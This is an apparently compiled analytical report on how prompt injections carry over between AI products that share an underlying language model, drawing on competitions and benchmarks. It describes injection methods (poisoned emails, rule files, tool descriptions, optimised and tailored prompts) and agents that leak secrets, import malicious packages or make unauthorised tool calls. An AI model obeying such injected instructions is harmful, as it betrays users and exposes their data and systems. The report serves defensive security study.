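# Reuse of Prompt Injections Across Products Built on the Same Language Model

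## One language model behind many products

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The text can be in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user. Most companies that offer AI products build their software around a language model that another company trained, so thousands of products run on a small number of models. An injection that works against one product may therefore work against many others.

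### From a model to a product

A language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training also shapes the continuation so that the model answers questions and carries out instructions. A company can build a product on the model by sending text to the provider's servers through a programming interface and receiving the model's output, in which case the weights never leave the provider. If the developer has published the weights, the company can instead download them and run the model on its own machines or on the user's laptop.

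By itself, the model only turns text into more text. The rest of the product is the scaffold: a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools the model can call, a memory, filters, and the code that assembles all of this into a single input. A deployment is one product or agent in use, including both model and scaffold. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together in an agent, which is a product that acts through tools. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database and reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its parameters. The scaffold executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats.

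Take two invented products, an email assistant and a coding agent, whose developers both chose the same model.

| | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the same | the same |
| System prompt | rules on tone, privacy and whom to answer | rules on code style, testing and which folders to touch |
| Tools | search the mailbox, read a message, send a reply | read a file, edit a file, run a command |
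| Text from outsiders | incoming mail and attachments | shared code, documentation, bug reports |
| What a hijack could do | leak private correspondence | plant or run malicious code |

Suppose an email assistant and a coding agent are built on the same language model *f*. Each gives the model a system prompt *s*, a user's request *u* and some outside content *d*. When the outside content is the same, the email assistant computes *f*(*s*₁, *u*₁, *d*) and the coding agent computes *f*(*s*₂, *u*₂, *d*). If an attacker controls only *d*, how likely an injection is to have the same effect in both products depends almost entirely on how little that effect changes with *s* and *u*.

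Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells something close to this pair. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes the company's October 2026 stock-market filing, in which Anthropic tells investors that customers build on the same "primitives" it uses for its own applications. Those applications include Claude Code, a coding agent, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads files and operates other software. Rijo also reports 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark, though the number of deployments behind these accounts could be much higher.

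### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

An attacker carries out a direct prompt injection by typing text into a product's input box, and an indirect one by placing text in content the model will read while working for someone else. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples of indirect injection. In the first, a user asks an AI to compare apartments, and text inside one listing makes it recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. In the second, a user asks an agent to handle the night's email, and one message leads it to find bank statements and send them to the attacker. Indirect injection matters most for reuse because a single poisoned web page can reach any product that browses it, while a direct attack requires the attacker to use each product in turn.

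Conventional programs can keep different inputs in separate channels, but an agent, as Wang and colleagues explain, puts the developer's rules, the user's request and the tools' output into one context. Markers separate these pieces, but the markers are also text, and the model processes everything as one sequence. Nothing in this arrangement forces the model to treat a sentence from a stranger's email as mere information, so a sentence written like an instruction can act as one. Developers cannot simply remove the tendency to follow instructions, because that tendency makes the model useful.

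The weakness does not depend on where the model runs. In *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, the browser company Brave reports tests of one product that runs in the cloud and one that runs locally. The testers asked Mozilla Tabstack, a cloud service that browses the web for AI agents, to summarise a page on which they had hidden instructions. Instead of producing the summary, Tabstack opened a form the testers controlled, filled it in with the conversation history and submitted it. The other product, Cotypist, is an autocomplete program whose model runs entirely on the user's Mac. Instructions in a local document changed the words it suggested and could make it suggest the user's credentials, though the user still had to press a key to accept them. The attacks had different goals and reached the models by different routes, so together they are evidence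 of a common cause, but not that the same text would work on both products.

Developers train models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI says it trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and calls robustness to such attacks "a hard, open problem". It also describes protections tailored to each product, such as asking the user to approve certain links. Every product built on the same weights shares any resistance that training adds, along with any gaps it leaves, while a link-approval step protects only the product that has it.

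### Measuring success and reuse

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the injection achieves the attacker's stated goal. It depends heavily on which attempts the researchers count. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much. University researchers in Canada, China and Sweden hardened small models against injection and then attacked them. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts, on average. Attackers that could rewrite their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them.

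Both numbers are attack success rates, but they differ in how persistent the attacker was, which tasks were chosen, and whether success is counted per try or per task. The choice of unit alone can change the rate greatly. A 10% success rate on 40 tasks means the attacker succeeded on four of them. If the attacker made all 250 tries on every task and succeeded only once on each of those four, the rate per try would be four in 10,000, or 0.04%.

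A transfer rate is the share of injections successful in one deployment or model that also succeed in another. If *A* is the set of injections that work on the email assistant and *B* the set that work on the coding agent, the transfer rate from the email assistant to the coding agent is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|. The rate can differ in the opposite direction, where the denominator is |*B*|. For example, if an attacker tries 200 injections on both products, 50 might work on the email assistant, 120 on the coding agent, and 30 on both. The transfer rate from the email assistant to the coding agent is then 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the rate in the opposite direction is 30 out of 120, or 25%.

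A transfer rate also needs a baseline. In the example, 120 of the 200 injections, or 60%, succeed against the coding agent. The transfer rate is also 60%, so an injection's success against the email assistant gives the attacker no information about whether it will work on the coding agent. A high transfer rate supports the idea of a shared flaw only if it exceeds the rate at which untested injections succeed on the same target.

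Verbatim reuse means sending the same text unchanged to a new deployment, which takes almost no effort per target. Template reuse keeps the text's structure and changes only details such as tool names or the goal, which requires some knowledge of the product. Strategy reuse keeps only the general idea, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, so the attacker has to write new text and do more testing. Templates are common in the research literature. Wang and colleagues sorted 37 attack papers by how the attacker produces the text, and the largest group, with 16 papers, used templates written by hand.

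Researchers who count distinct texts can badly overestimate how many distinct attacks they have. In an experiment Zorz describes, two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection separately and tested each version against three attack methods it had not been trained on. In the worst case for each version, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger collection and 11 of 40 against the other.

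The researchers offer a partial explanation: once a tool finds a trick that works, it repeats it on task after task. Both tools had checks to force variety, but the checks measured wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The test used only forty tasks, though the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tried. If the explanation is right, a few strategies account for thousands of successes, and a text that fails when an attacker copies it word for word may still contain an idea that works.

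### The claim and its two assumptions

This section examines the claim that if a prompt injection works against one product, it has exposed a weakness in the underlying model and will work against every product built on that model. The claim is plausible because the confusion of instructions with data happens inside the model, and every product uses the same weights, with the same gaps in training.

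The claim assumes that an injection still works when the system prompt, request and tools around it change. There is some reason to doubt this even before looking at measured transfer rates. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities. If so, a successful injection shows that a particular deployment is vulnerable, and it takes measurement to find out how much of that vulnerability comes from the model. Developers publish little that would help with this. Only four of the 30 agents had a safety document specific to the agent rather than the underlying model.

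The other assumption is that the attacker can get the text to the model in the other products. Anyone can send mail to an email assistant, but to reach a coding agent, an attacker has to put the text in something a programmer will open, such as a shared code library. Some products are harder still to reach. Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot, works mainly on a company's internal databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox that limits its effect on the outside world. This probably also makes it harder for outsiders to get text to the model, though not impossible, since customer records often contain text that customers wrote.

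An attacker needs an injection both to transfer to a product and to be delivered to it, and either can fail without the other. An injection that would work on every deployment of a model is of little use against deployments that never read outside content.

### How concentrated the use of models is

How much the claim matters depends on how many products share a model. Staufer and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2025, almost all of the 30 prominent agents they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. The researchers warn that this dependence creates potential single points of failure, and they list safety regressions among the risks. Their sample leans toward large developers and general-purpose products, so it provides less evidence about small developers or specialised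 products.

The best figures come from finance. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from Cambridge with partners including the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used models from nearly two of the four developers. About 63% of firms had built internal workflows on external models.

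British figures point the same way, but less directly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the top three suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named. A Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), describes a newer survey of about 100 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. In that survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and 81% of firms relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about security. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of relationships, but that figure covers cloud services and computing power, not models. The Financial Stability Board, or FSB (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also warned that generative AI depends on a small number of key suppliers, including suppliers of pre-trained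 models.

The evidence above measures shared providers or model families. Two products share a model in the strict sense only if they run identical weights, which is a much narrower condition. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic" but counts 453 text models from 47 developers in April 2026, up from 22 models from 9 developers in January 2024. It also notes that data on market shares is hard to obtain, and that a developer typically stays among those with the best models for the price for only a few months. Two firms that report using OpenAI may well be running different GPT models, and an injection would then have to work on both models to be reused.

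Even customers of the same product may use different models. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let the customer choose among model providers. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically.

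## What carries over between products that run the same model

When two products run identical weights, the shared model only partly determines whether an injection that worked in one will work in the other. The second product's developer has written different rules, connected different tools and perhaps added a filter, all of which can affect the result.

### Five steps to a successful injection

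In every deployment, an indirect injection has to complete five steps:

1. The product puts the text into the model's input. If an email assistant summarises only the two newest messages, an injection in the third does nothing.
2. The text escapes any filter that the developer uses to block suspicious content.
3. The model obeys the text instead of treating it as information.
4. The model calls a tool that can carry out the attacker's goal, so the product must have such a tool.
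5. The model gives the tool the right arguments, such as the attacker's address and not a colleague's.

Call these events *R* (read), *E* (escapes), *O* (obeyed), *T* (tool) and *A* (arguments). The probability that the injection succeeds is then

P(success) = P(*R*) × P(*E* | *R*) × P(*O* | *R*, *E*) × P(*T* | *R*, *E*, *O*) × P(*A* | *R*, *E*, *O*, *T*)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the chance that an injection completes one step if it has completed all the earlier ones.

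Products that run the same model mainly share the chance that the model obeys an injected instruction. The content each product fetches determines whether the model reads the injection, the product's filters determine whether they catch it, and the tools the developer connected determine whether the model has a suitable one to use. The arguments of the tool call carry over only partly, because the model writes them but the tool's format and the information in the input differ between products.

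As a hypothetical example, suppose an email assistant and a coding agent share a model that obeys a certain injection half the time in both. In the email assistant, the factors are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 1 and 0.8, which multiply to about 29%. The coding agent rarely opens the attacker's file, has a stricter filter and does not always have a suitable tool, so its factors are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which multiply to 2.4%. The injection is twelve times less likely to succeed in the coding agent, even though the model's rate of obeying it is the same.

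A model may obey an injected text when it appears with one system prompt and user request, but ignore the same text when it appears with others. How often this happens has to be measured.

### Where attacks fail in one email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that produced the best data on the separate steps. In its main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams attacked a simulated email assistant. An attacker could send a simulated user one email, and the user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of the latest messages. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email the user had not asked for, with the recipient and content the organisers had specified. In the hardest of the four scenarios, the content had to include a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox.

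The assistant ran either Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers protected it with different defences. Some were filters: a text classifier, a second language model acting as judge, and a detector that checked the model's internal activity for signs that it had drifted from the user's task. Another defence, spotlighting, marked the emails as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside them, but did not block anything. Teams knew which defence they faced and learned which steps each attempt had completed, but they could not see the assistant's answers.

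| Stage | Submissions remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved and given to the model | 362,000 | 98% |
| Undetected | 180,000 | 50% |
| Called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Right recipient | 6,100 | 85% |
| Right content | 3,000 | 49% |

The shares multiply to about 0.8%, the overall success rate. The 4% covers both obeying and calling the tool, because the competition did not separate the two. The last two rows together make up the arguments step, where more than half of the attacks that reached a tool call failed.

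Two of the percentages make the attacker's job look easier than it usually is. In half of the scenarios the assistant always retrieved the attacker's email, and in all of them the email was certain to reach the mailbox. The 50% of submissions that escaped detection also includes every submission against spotlighting alone, which was tested without a detection filter.

The steps are not independent either. The organisers recorded what the model did with the 183,000 submissions that a filter detected. The model called the email tool for 34,000 of them, or 19%, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as a trade-off, in which text that is more likely to make the model act is also easier to detect. The formula therefore has to use conditional probabilities. About 11% of all retrieved submissions triggered the tool, and about half escaped detection. If these two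 outcomes were independent, 5.7% of submissions would have done both, but only 2% did.

Among the detected submissions, 21,400 produced an email with the right recipient and content and were stopped only by the filter. That is about seven times the number that officially succeeded. An attacker who fails against a well-defended product may therefore already have text that works on a less defended product with the same model. Text that gets past a filter is less certain to work on other products, because softening it to avoid detection may have made it less effective at controlling the model.

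Filters also differ greatly in how many attacks they catch. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran every filter on the 25,323 distinct attacks that had triggered the email tool in the main phase. The original text classifier caught 60%, while the judge model caught 99.4%. If two products shared a model and differed only in which of these two filters they used, about 40% of the attacks would reach the model in one product and 0.6% in the other. The winning teams reported that prompts which beat the strongest defence usually worked in the other set-ups too, though this is their impression and not a measured rate. An attacker who wants reusable text might therefore do best to develop it against a hard target.

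### The same prompts in a different product

After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the collected prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model that had not been part of it. In the original email assistant, 58% of the prompts led GPT-4o to make an unauthorised tool call. The researchers then put the same prompts into a simple coding agent with a different system prompt, tools and task. The emails were entries in a data file, and the user asked the agent to analyse the file and summarise its topics. The success rate fell to 37%.

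The fall in success rate from 58% to 37% shows how well injections carry over between products on one model, because GPT-4o was the target both times. The 58% alone is not evidence of this, since the teams had written the prompts against other models. The fall measures the combined effect of changing the scaffold and the user's request. The coding agent still had a tool for sending email, supposedly for alerts and test results, so the experiment did not test what happens when the tool is missing. Any unauthorised call counted as a success, even if its arguments were wrong. The experiment therefore tested little besides whether the model obeyed the injection, and obedience fell by about a third.

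The researchers also had a language model rewrite successful attacks for two new goals, uploading a file to the attacker's server and deleting calendar entries. These versions worked on GPT-4o in 28% and 45% of cases, respectively. This is closer to template reuse than to verbatim reuse, and it required no further testing against the target. Success rates differed nearly as much between the two goals as between the two products, so the attacker's goal may matter about as much as the product.

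The transfer rate depends on how many prompts worked in both products, so success rates of 58% and 37% give only a range for it. If a share *a* of the prompts works in one product and a share *b* of the same prompts works in another, the share that works in both is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). Dividing these limits by *a* gives the range for the transfer rate from the first product to the second, which is 0% to 64% in the GPT-4o experiment. The true value is probably nearer the top, since a prompt that is persuasive in one setting presumably stays somewhat persuasive in another, but the published rates are not enough to confirm this.

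Tests on commercial products give similar numbers. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 314 injections on two closed-source coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with the same model selected in both. They hid each injection in a file of coding rules, the kind programmers often download to guide an agent's style, and asked the tool to tidy up a project according to those rules. The injections were instructions to run commands from a public library of security tests. Both products could run commands without asking the user.

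| Model | Success in one product | Success in the other | Possible transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Email assistant, 58% | Coding agent, 37% | 0–64% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Cursor, 69.1% | GitHub Copilot, 52.2% | 31–76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cursor, 76.8% | GitHub Copilot, 41.1% | 23–54% |

With 314 injections, gaps of 17 and 36 percentage points are too large to be chance. But some of the difference may come from speed rather than how often the products follow injections, since each run had a three-minute limit and a slower product might look safer than it is. Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor but the less vulnerable one in Copilot, so a ranking of models by their resistance to injection in one product may not hold in another.

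### One prompt on six coding frameworks

In the experiments so far, researchers moved hundreds of prompts between two products. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead moved a single optimised prompt between six open-source coding frameworks that serve as scaffolds for coding agents.

The attacker in this study wants the agent to write code that imports a malicious package in place of a popular one. The search method, PackHallu, starts with a plain instruction hidden in a rule file. A language model suggests why the instruction might fail and writes new versions. PackHallu scores each version on sample coding tasks, keeps the best five and repeats the process for 20 rounds. To save money, a single model call imitates the agent's work during the search. The researchers searched with one package, numpy,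 then attacked four others by changing only the package names. The attack is reused as a template across packages and verbatim across frameworks.

The source of the prompt was a framework called OpenHands running the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The researchers then tried it on five other frameworks with the same model. The table gives the average over the five packages, computed from the study's results for each package. (The overall average of 71.55% in the paper's text does not match those results, which give 75.5% for the five new frameworks.)

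| Framework | Imported the attacker's package | Attacker's code also ran | Imported, numpy tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (source) | 93.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Pi Coding Agent | 95.8% | 77.9% | 90.6% |
| Aider | 77.8% | 59.4% | 94.6% |
| Cline | 75.2% | 66.8% | 42.7% |
| Kilo Code | 68.6% | 60.6% | 18.3% |
| OpenCode | 60.3% | 51.6% | 15.9% |

This is strong evidence that a well-made injection can still work when the scaffold changes. A standard hand-written injection, tested on OpenHands with the same model, led to the import in only about 10% of tasks on average. The optimised prompt led to it six times as often on even the most resistant of the new frameworks. The hand-written injection might have done better on those frameworks than on OpenHands, but it would have had to do far better to account for the difference.

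The averages hide large differences between packages. On OpenCode, the prompt worked in 85% of the tasks involving pandas but only 16% of those involving numpy. On Aider, it worked in 50% of the pandas tasks and 95% of the numpy tasks. A framework's average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular attack would work there. The numpy results are less certain because another table in the paper lists 24.7% for numpy on OpenHands, not 81.8%, under what appears to be the same set-up. If the lower figure is right, the source average drops to about 82%, and the change of framework explains much less of the low numpy results on OpenCode and Kilo Code.

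The table also reports separately how often agents followed the injection and how often the attack succeeded. For the package matplotlib, agents running the same model on OpenHands and on Pi both imported the attacker's version in 97% of tasks. The attacker's code then ran and triggered a harmless marker, which stood in for an attack, in 86% of tasks on OpenHands but only 46% on Pi.

The Claude Code results show the same gap, although they don't concern a shared model, since both the framework and the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) differed from the source. The researchers sorted all 87 numpy runs by outcome. The attack succeeded in 27. In another 33, the agent first imported the malicious package, found that it was not installed, and went back to the real numpy without trying to install the malicious one. The agent initially followed the instruction in 60 of the 87 runs, or 69%, while the attack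 succeeded in 31%. A product that installed missing packages automatically might have turned many of those 33 failures into successes.

The prompt did much worse on larger tasks. Most of the tests asked the agent to write one file from scratch. When the researchers replayed the prompt on 43 tasks that required changes across an existing codebase, it succeeded in eight (18.6%). Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because the surrounding code makes the injection a smaller share of what the model reads. That is plausible, but these tasks also involved different packages and a different kind of work, and the researchers did not vary the length of the input separately. If the explanation is right, results from small test tasks will overstate how well an injection carries over to products that give the model a lot to read.

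### How much the scaffold can change

Whether a simpler injection works can depend almost entirely on the scaffold. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran seven coding frameworks on the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash. They mainly studied malicious code in software updates, but for comparison they also added an ordinary injection to the description of a text-cleaning tool, asking the model to make one extra tool call whenever it used the tool. The model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode, although the added text and the necessary tools were present in both.

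The model followed this injection almost every time in one product and never in another, although both used the same weights. Kan and colleagues think that the frameworks' own prompts and control code affect whether the model treats the injection as a normal part of using the tool, but they did not test this by changing those parts one at a time.

Agents again sometimes followed an injection without achieving the attacker's goal. In one of the three tests in Claude Code, the goal was to replace a research note with specific text. The agent overwrote the note in all 100 tasks but used the specified text in only 23. In many such failures across the frameworks, the agent filled the note with the output of its normal work. A strict attack success rate counts these cases as failures, even though the agent damaged the note.

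PackHallu's prompt kept most of its effect on OpenCode, while this one had none. The models, channels and goals all differ, so no single explanation is certain. One likely reason is that PackHallu's prompt had been through 20 rounds of improvement. If an injection only just persuades the model in one product, a small change in the surrounding text can make it fail, while a more forceful injection can still work. The channel may also matter, because rule files are supposed to contain instructions, which gives an agent good reason to follow them, whereas a tool description mostly contains facts about the tool.

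*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller difference. Its test cases place an injection in a skill file (a set of working instructions for the agent), an email or a web page, and then run the agent through a realistic working session of up to 64 turns. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases on the scaffold OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot. The attacks succeeded slightly more often on the other two scaffolds even though the researchers had refined them through many rounds of testing with OpenClaw agents. NemoClaw's similar result is less surprising because it is a more tightly controlled environment for running OpenClaw.

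These differences are small enough to be chance. The benchmark has 40 cases for each channel, but the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw only make sense if there were 24. For example, the rate for web pages on Nanobot is 33.3%, which is 8 out of 24 but not a whole number out of 40. This conflicts with the paper's total of 2,520 runs, which implies that every set-up faced all 120 cases. If the smaller number is correct, the scaffolds did not face the same attacks, and random variation could easily produce a gap of 8.6 percentage points. Wei and colleagues also stress that skill files were the most effective channel on OpenClaw, while email was on Nanobot, but with 24 cases per channel the difference on Nanobot would be only three cases.

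### The user's request and the surroundings

Two customers of the same product share its scaffold as well as its model, but their requests and files differ. The wording of the request seems to matter much less than the wording of the injection. Liu and colleagues tried 20 of their injections in Cursor with five different user requests, including some that did not mention the poisoned file and one that set a different task. With each request, between 15 and 19 of the 20 injections worked. The researchers also removed parts of the wording that made the injected command seem like a legitimate and urgent part of the job. One of the resulting versions worked in none of the 20 cases, and another worked in one.

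If this holds more widely, it helps attackers who want to reuse text, since they control the injection but not the user's request. However, the evidence is a small test in one product, where the agent tended to find and read the rule file whatever the user asked. An agent doesn't have the same tendency to read an email containing an injection when the user never asks about email.

Whether an injection succeeds can depend heavily on the contents of the workspace. Wei and colleagues ran eight test cases, each with five secret values planted in the user's files and a malicious email that tried to extract them. When the files named coworkers whose names matched the senders of the malicious emails, the agent leaked all 40 values. When the researchers replaced the names in the workspace with job titles and left the attack unchanged, the agent leaked 19. They conclude that the agent had been checking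 whether the sender was named in the workspace.

The same text, sent to the same product with the same model, can lose half its effect because of an ordinary difference between two offices. An attacker might restore the effect by looking up the names of a target's colleagues. This takes new work for each target, but the work is easy and needs no knowledge of language models.

### What the attacker gains from tailoring

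An attacker who knows more about the target product can rewrite the injection to fit its system prompt. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. It ran simulated versions of five coding agents, all on Claude Sonnet 4, using system prompts and tool definitions leaked from the real products. The attacker adds a malicious tool whose description contains the injection. The injection succeeds if the agent runs a given command regardless of what the user asks for. All five agents already had a tool for running commands, so the fourth step was always possible.

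A language model wrote the descriptions and improved them over 20 rounds, using the target's responses to sample requests. In the full version of the method, the model could also read the target's internal prompt, copy the style of the target's other tools and look for the rule behind each refusal. The table shows success rates with two sample requests. Each figure for a single agent comes from 100 tests.

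| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Related public prompt | Exact internal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

Without access to the product's system prompt, the attack succeeded 20% of the time on average. With a related public prompt, such as one from another version of the product, it succeeded 71% of the time, no worse than with the exact prompt. Keeping a system prompt secret may therefore offer little protection if older or similar prompts have already leaked. With the exact prompt and eight sample requests, the average rose to 87%.

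Xie and colleagues optimised a separate description for each agent, so these rates measure the value of tailoring an attack, not what happens when an attacker sends the same text to all five. Even the 20% includes some tailoring, because the search still used the target's responses. The results are still relevant to reuse because success varied widely between products running the same model. Without the internal prompt, the same search succeeded 61% of the time on one product and never on another. If the model alone determined the outcome, the rates in the first column would be roughly equal.

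They also suggest that an attacker moving between products may get more use from the method of producing an injection than from its text. This method takes a system prompt as input and produces an injection tailored to it, so the attacker can reuse the method on each new product but has to run the search again.

### Simulations, closed products and selected attacks

Xie and colleagues then tested their best descriptions on the five real products, where the average success rate was 50%, down from 87% on the simulated agents. They attributed the drop to the products' own defences and to the general gap between simulation and reality. A hand-written attack used for comparison fell from 50% on the simulated agents to 2% on the real products. Its success ranged from 20% to 78% across the simulated agents but never exceeded 3% on any real product.

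That is a reason to be careful with the fall from 58% to 37% in the GPT-4o experiment, where both products were simulations. The open-source frameworks that Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested are real software, but the researchers turned off the steps where a user would normally confirm an action. Liu and colleagues did the same with Cursor and Copilot. The researchers in all of these studies also placed the injection where the agent was likely to find it. The measured rates therefore mostly concern the later steps and are little evidence of how often an attacker could reach the second product.

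Few studies directly compare closed commercial products known to share a model. The clearest comparison is between Cursor and Copilot, but both are coding tools from 2025, and they were tested on one project with one run for each injection. None of the studies compares a commercial email assistant with a commercial coding agent on the same weights, although a claim of universal reuse would have to hold across products that different. Such comparisons are also hard for outsiders to run, because a company can add a filter or change its system prompt without telling anyone.

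The choice of attacks also affects the results. In the email competition, only about 11% of retrieved submissions triggered the tool, so a rate of 58% on a new model suggests that the replay consisted largely of prompts that had worked before. Those are the right prompts for studying reuse, since an attacker would not bother to reuse a failure, but their success rate does not show how often a typical injection works. They would probably do worse in any other product, because they had worked in an email assistant. Prompts that had worked in a coding agent might do similarly worse in the email assistant, in which case the lower figure for coding agents would not mean that they are safer.

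Most of these experiments also replay fixed text, which can greatly understate the danger from an attacker who adapts it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections against web-browsing agents, tested seven agents and found that the original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task and revised the text in response to what the agent did, the success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

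## Reuse across model families, versions and distilled copies

The experiments so far kept the model the same and changed the product. Testing the same product with different models shows whether injections can be reused only across products that share a model. If injections often work on models from several developers, an attacker doesn't need to know which model a product runs, and a company gains little protection by picking a different model from its competitors.

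### One set of attacks on many models

The largest experiment of this kind came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

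The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. In each scenario, the model received a prepared transcript of a working session, and the participant wrote part of the outside content at the end of it. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the model take a specific harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Participants could read the transcript and knew which action to cause, which made the task easier than a real attack. The website hid the names of the models they were attacking. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

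The researchers then sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on every model, using the same transcript each time, but skipped the screenshot scenarios for models that cannot read images.

| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | | 44–81% |
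| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken Opus worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while none that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that beat a resistant model therefore seem far more reusable than attacks that beat a weak one. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's tests of 50 agents, Zou puts the share of attacks that also work on other models at 15% to 50%, without separating them by source model.

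The full set of 2,679 attacks is a fairer baseline for these rates than untested text, which succeeded at most 8.5% of the time on any model but includes rough drafts that no attacker would reuse. Every attack in the full set had already succeeded at least once. On Qwen3 VL, the full set succeeded 53% of the time and the attacks that had beaten Opus at most 81%, a difference of no more than 28 percentage points. On Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added for the rerun, the full set succeeded 16% of the time and the Opus attacks at least 44%. Success against Opus is therefore most informative about how an attack will do on other resistant models.

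Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That is plausible, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Participants succeeded against Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and these may have been the easiest scenarios on every model. Participants could also try attacks on one model that had already worked on another, which the researchers say may inflate the transfer rates. Some of the 44 Opus attacks may have worked on several weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus. Because there are only 44 of these attacks, each of their transfer rates has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points.

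### Attacks that fail the second time

Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, and for some of the weaker models, about half or more worked again. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different actions. Another language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid the attack, which probably adds some noise to the results.

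When researchers keep only the texts that succeeded in a first run, the success rate tends to fall in a second. Suppose participants submit 500 texts, of which 100 work 80% of the time and 400 work 10% of the time. On average, the first run produces 80 successes from the reliable texts and 40 from the unreliable ones. If the researchers run those 120 again, they can expect 64 + 4 = 68 successes, or 57%. The model hasn't changed, but a third of the 120 are unreliable texts that happened to work in the first run.

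The repeat-run rate is the practical limit on reuse between products that run the same model. In the example, the transfer rate between two identical products would be 57%, not 100%. A measured rate of 30% would therefore mean about half of the repeatable effect had carried over. The limit is less strict when the model changes, because text that works only half the time on a resistant model may work more reliably on a weak one.

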